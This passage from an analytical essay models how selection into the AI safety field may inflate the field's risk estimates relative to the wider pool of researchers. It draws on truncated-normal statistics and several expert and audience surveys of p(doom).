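The result in the top row has a proof that needs neither a cutoff nor a bell curve. Let q be a person's chance of entering, given her estimate. Weighting each error by q and dividing by the share entering gives

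selection bias = covariance of ε and q / share entering

The covariance is positive whenever people with higher estimates are more likely to enter, regardless of the shape of the errors or how gradually q rises. The bias is zero if q is the same for everyone, and negative if the more worried people are less likely to enter, as in the example where their cutoffs were too high.

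## Inferring the pool's view from the entrants

The calculations so far have started with the pool and derived the entrants' estimates. A pollster can survey only the entrants, but wants to know what everyone who considered the risk concluded, including the people who stayed out. She can use the model to infer this if she knows the share who entered and the mean and standard deviation of the entrants' log-odds.

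### The reference case in reverse

Suppose she finds that 15% of the pool entered, and that the entrants' estimates centre on 35% with a standard deviation of 0.66.

1. The share gives the standardised cutoff. The point on the bell curve with 15% of the area above it is α = 1.04, and there λ = 1.55.
2. The spread gives the noise. By the variance formula, entrants' estimates have 0.44 times the standard deviation of the pool's when 15% enter, so σ = 0.66/0.44 = 1.5.
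3. The average gives the benchmark. An average of 35% is −0.62 in log-odds, so θ = −0.62 − 1.5 × 1.55 = −2.94, or 5%.

The first step is the weak point because the other two depend on it. If the pool is twice as large as she thought, only 7.5% of it entered, so α is 1.44 and λ is 1.89. The entrants' spread is then 0.39 times the pool's, which makes σ 1.68. The same survey would imply a benchmark of −0.62 − 1.68 × 1.89 = −3.79, or 2.2%.

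| Actual size of the pool | Share entering | Implied noise | Implied cutoff | Implied benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half her guess | 30% | 1.28 | 19% | 11% |
| Her guess | 15% | 1.50 | 20% | 5% |
| Twice her guess | 7.5% | 1.68 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Ten times her guess | 1.5% | 2.04 | 21% | 0.3% |

The implied cutoff barely changes, so she can't tell which row is right from the lowest estimates in the field. The four fields would differ mainly in the skewness of their estimates, which rises from 1.18 in the top row to 1.57 in the bottom one. But in a sample of 100, skewness varies by 0.2 or more by chance.

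Errors in the other two inputs change the implied benchmark less. It falls from 5% to 4% if the spread is 10% larger than assumed, and rises to 6% if the entrants centre on 40% rather than 35%.

Assuming a single cutoff when people's cutoffs differ is a more serious mistake. If cutoffs vary as much as estimates do, 23% of the reference pool enters, and the entrants centre on 18% with a standard deviation of 1.18. A pollster who assumed a single cutoff would attribute that wide spread to noise and conclude that the pool centres on about 0.85%. Her correction would understate the odds sixfold, a larger error than leaving the average uncorrected, which overstates them fourfold.

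### Estimating without a headcount

Statisticians have long tried to estimate a pool's mean and spread without knowing what share of it enters. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018) traces the problem to Francis Galton, who studied the running times of trotting horses. Nobody had kept records of the slower horses, so he didn't know how many were missing. He assumed the times of all the horses followed a normal distribution, and estimated its mean and standard deviation from the fast ones. The statistician Ronald Fisher later applied maximum likelihood to the problem, which picks the curve that makes the observed values most probable.

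No formula gives that curve directly. According to *Modeling Variables with a Detection Limit using a Truncated Normal Distribution* (2019), A. C. Cohen described in 1950 how to find it by repeated approximation, and Amemiya showed in 1973 that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. *Method of Winsorized Moments for Robust Fitting of Truncated and Censored Lognormal* (2022) credits Cohen with a 1951 version that uses the sample's moments, such as its average and variance.

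In the moments version, a pollster who knows the cutoff can replace the headcount with the ratio of the entrants' standard deviation to their average excess over the cutoff. For a normal distribution, this ratio depends only on α. In the reference case it is 0.66/0.78, or about 0.85. But the ratio changes very slowly with α, which makes the inference hard for AI risk. If she measured a standard deviation of 0.68 instead of 0.66, she would infer a benchmark of 2.2% instead of 5%, and if she measured 0.64, she would infer 9%. With 100 entrants, the sampling error in the standard deviation is about 0.07, so she would need thousands for a useful answer.

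*Non-Steepness and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2023) shows that when the mean and the variance are both unknown, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. With a single cutoff, this happens when the sample's standard deviation is at least as large as its average excess over the cutoff. A true normal tail never has that property, but a small sample can have it by chance. Some combination of a lower mean and a larger variance then always fits the sample better, so no estimate fits best.

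The 2018 paper proves that accurate estimates are possible, even for many variables at once, if a non-negligible part of the distribution survives the truncation and the statistician can check whether any given value would have survived. In the AI risk field, the surviving share may be tiny and nobody knows the cutoff. *Estimation of Parameters of the Truncated Normal Distribution with Unknown Bounds* (2026) addresses the problem of an unknown cutoff, but its methods still require the underlying distribution to be normal.

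### Who belongs to the pool

If the pollster can't use the shape of the estimates in place of a headcount, the pollster has to decide whom to count. The pool leaves out people who never considered the risk, and it should also leave out people who couldn't have changed jobs whatever they believed.

The largest source of information is a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. The survey asked how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% of those asked said the topic was a particular interest.

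Suppose that the field has 1,100 members, as McAleese estimated, and that their risk estimates resemble those of the reference entrants. If the pool is the 10.3% of authors with a particular interest, or about 2,000 people, then 53% of it enters and the implied benchmark is 19%. The benchmark falls to 1.5% if the pool is all 20,000 authors, and to 0.03% if it is the 519,000 AI developers that CSET counted in the United States. These pools are crude, since many members of the field never published at an AI conference, but each is about as defensible as the others.

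A survey of AI researchers can also substitute for a survey of the pool, which would make the inversion unnecessary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023. Each received one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
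|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Humans cannot control advanced AI, which causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In the top row the median is 5%, yet almost half of the respondents gave at least 10%. Very few can have answered between those two values, so people were probably choosing round numbers. A smooth bell curve describes such answers only roughly.

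Researchers concerned about AI risk may have been more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the median. But people who had barely considered the risk before the survey don't quite represent the pool, because they never faced the decision to enter the field.

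### The 2022 tournament

A sharp cutoff gives entrants' estimates a long upper tail in log-odds, but the estimates of the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament skew the other way. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the quartiles of their estimates of extinction by 2100 as 0.25%, 3% and 12%, or −5.99, −3.48 and −1.99 in log-odds. The median is therefore 2.5 above the lower quartile and only 1.5 below the upper one, whereas among the reference entrants the upper gap is about 1.5 times the lower one. This discrepancy is hard to see in percentages, because the tournament's upper gap (9 points) is then larger than its lower gap (less than 3).

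Varying cutoffs make the upper tail less pronounced but don't produce a long lower tail, as long as more worried people are more likely to enter. A long lower tail therefore suggests that the pool itself was skewed, or that these experts hadn't passed through this kind of cutoff.

The difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament's AI forecasts with its organisers, reported that only 29 AI experts answered the question. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for their median. A median of 1.8% would make the two gaps equal.

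The panel, which included many AI experts from outside the AI risk field, is an imperfect test for other reasons too. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts (across all subjects) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would filter the panel further, and quoted the report's warning that those who signed up may not represent experts in their fields.

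The extinction question may also have been the wrong one for detecting a cutoff. Extinction in the tournament meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The same experts gave a median estimate of 12% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Someone could join the field because of that risk and still give a very low estimate for extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of a similar catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The report gives no quartiles for these answers, but the two medians are 1.7 apart in log-odds, which is more than the noise in the reference case. Two experts who agree about the risk in each scenario could still give very different overall estimates because they expect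 different rates of progress, and the inversion would treat that disagreement as random error.

### AI safety leaders in 2026

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives newer quartiles, from 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field. In February 2026 their median estimate of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with quartiles of 14% and 50%. In log-odds, the upper quartile is 1.10 from the median and the lower quartile is 0.72 from it, a ratio of about 1.5, which is the kind of asymmetry a cutoff produces.

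We can infer little about the pool by fitting the model to these quartiles, because each row of the next table reproduces all three to within two percentage points.

| Assumed share entering | Implied noise | Implied cutoff | Implied benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 8% | 2.1% |
| 15% | 3.2 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 7.5% | 3.7 | 9% | 0.05% |

We can use the 2023 survey to choose between the rows if AI researchers can stand in for the pool. A bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 2.4, matches the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. The part of that curve above 7% has a median of 25% and quartiles of 13% and 50%, and the mean of its percentages is 34%, the same as the leaders' mean. We fitted only the cutoff, to match the leaders' median, and the quartiles and mean follow from it.

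The match is better than one would expect from such a simple model, but it is weak evidence for selection. A cutoff of 7% would admit about 44% of AI researchers, and far fewer than that work on AI safety. Other obstacles would have to keep out most of the researchers above the cutoff, regardless of their estimates. The questions also differed, since the leaders considered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI. The surveys were also more than two years apart.

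An explanation with no cutoff fits the survey almost as well. In this explanation, studying the subject moves people's estimates to a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 25% with a standard deviation of 1.35. Its quartiles are 12% and 45%, and its mean is 31%. The survey had 59 respondents, too few to rule this out.

The organisers also filtered the respondents by choosing whom to invite. One commenter objected that they had invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of views, and guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it smaller than the commenter implied. If invitations depended on beliefs, the respondents' average reflects the organisers' preferences as well as the respondents' decisions to enter the field.

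The tournament results suggest that asking entrants what everyone else thinks wouldn't work well as a substitute for the formula. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most convinced of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

### The Harvard audience

People choose to attend a public talk, which makes its audience a useful comparison. Kestin and Soares found that the 89 respondents at their Harvard talk, about half of the audience, gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand. The mean among AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 16.2%.

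Selection can explain more of this gap with the researchers' spread of 2.4 than with the reference noise. If the audience had been everyone with an estimate above 5%, its median would have been 21% rather than 13%. But the audience's median was about 50%, which would require that only people with estimates above 25% attended, a strangely high threshold for an evening event.

Besides selection, possible causes include the different populations, the later date and the instruction to assume unimpeded AI companies. Kestin and Soares also noted that the audience chose from seven ranges, while the researchers typed in a number. They added that the researchers may be a biased basis for comparison, because technical knowledge could raise their estimates, while people who choose to build AI may lean towards thinking it safe. The ranges also prevent a proper inversion, because the lowest, "under 5%",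 includes both an answer of 4% and an answer of one in a million, which differ by more than 10 in log-odds.

### Learning and selection leave the same pattern

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the least concerned knew the least about AI safety. Safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Field suggests that safety advocates should begin by explaining the basic concepts, but the sceptics would not necessarily worry if they read more.

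An invented example with 200 experts shows why the pattern can't settle this.

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Know the safety literature | 60 | 40 |
| Don't know it | 20 | 80 |

Either learning or selection could explain why 60 of the 100 experts who read the literature are worried, compared with 20 of the 100 who didn't. In the learning case, 20% of all the experts were worried at first, and a random half then read the literature, which raised the figure in that half to 60%. In the selection case, 80 experts were worried from the start and 120 were not, and reading changed nobody's mind. Three-quarters of the worried experts chose to read the literature, but only a third of the others did. If everyone now read it, 60% would be worried in the first case and 40% in the second.

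Selection played some part in Field's sample. He emailed 1,090 people and 10% replied. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which presumably attracts people who already take the risk seriously. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, as one would expect if people study what interests them.

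The other surveys don't show Field's pattern. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, though rounding to 5% and 10% could hide a moderate difference. At Harvard, attendees' familiarity with the arguments was not significantly correlated with their estimates before the talk. Selective attendance could also explain this, since someone who knows little about AI risk has no reason to come unless she is worried, while someone who knows a lot may come out of professional interest. After the talk, the less familiar attendees gave higher estimates than the more familiar ones because they had raised their estimates more.

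To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to randomly assign the reading to people who hadn't chosen it, then measure their estimates some months later. A change in those estimates would show only that the literature persuades people, not that its arguments are correct.

### An error shared by the whole pool

Even with perfect data and the right assumptions, the inversion recovers only the centre of the pool's estimates. If a persuasive but mistaken book has raised everyone's log-odds, as in the earlier example, the result includes that error, which can't be detected from the share entering or the spread.

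Such errors can be enormous. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who gave extinction risk as odds put it about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views. But asking for a percentage may inflate everybody's answers, entrants' and outsiders' alike.

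In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that combining many forecasts makes them more accurate, since most forecasters might share the same biases. They gave the example of the logarithmic scoring rule, which infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens. An uncertain forecaster therefore does best to report the high end of her range.

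They also suggested that in the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. Any resulting error would arise after entry, so outsiders wouldn't share it. If it added 0.5 to every entrant's log-odds in the reference case, the field would centre on 47%, and the inversion would put the pool at 8% instead of 5%. A survey of people who stayed out could expose this mistake, because their average would be too low to fit a pool centred on 8%. If the whole pool shared an error, though, finding it would take an argument about AI itself, such as one showing that a premise nearly everyone had accepted is false, because no survey could reveal it.
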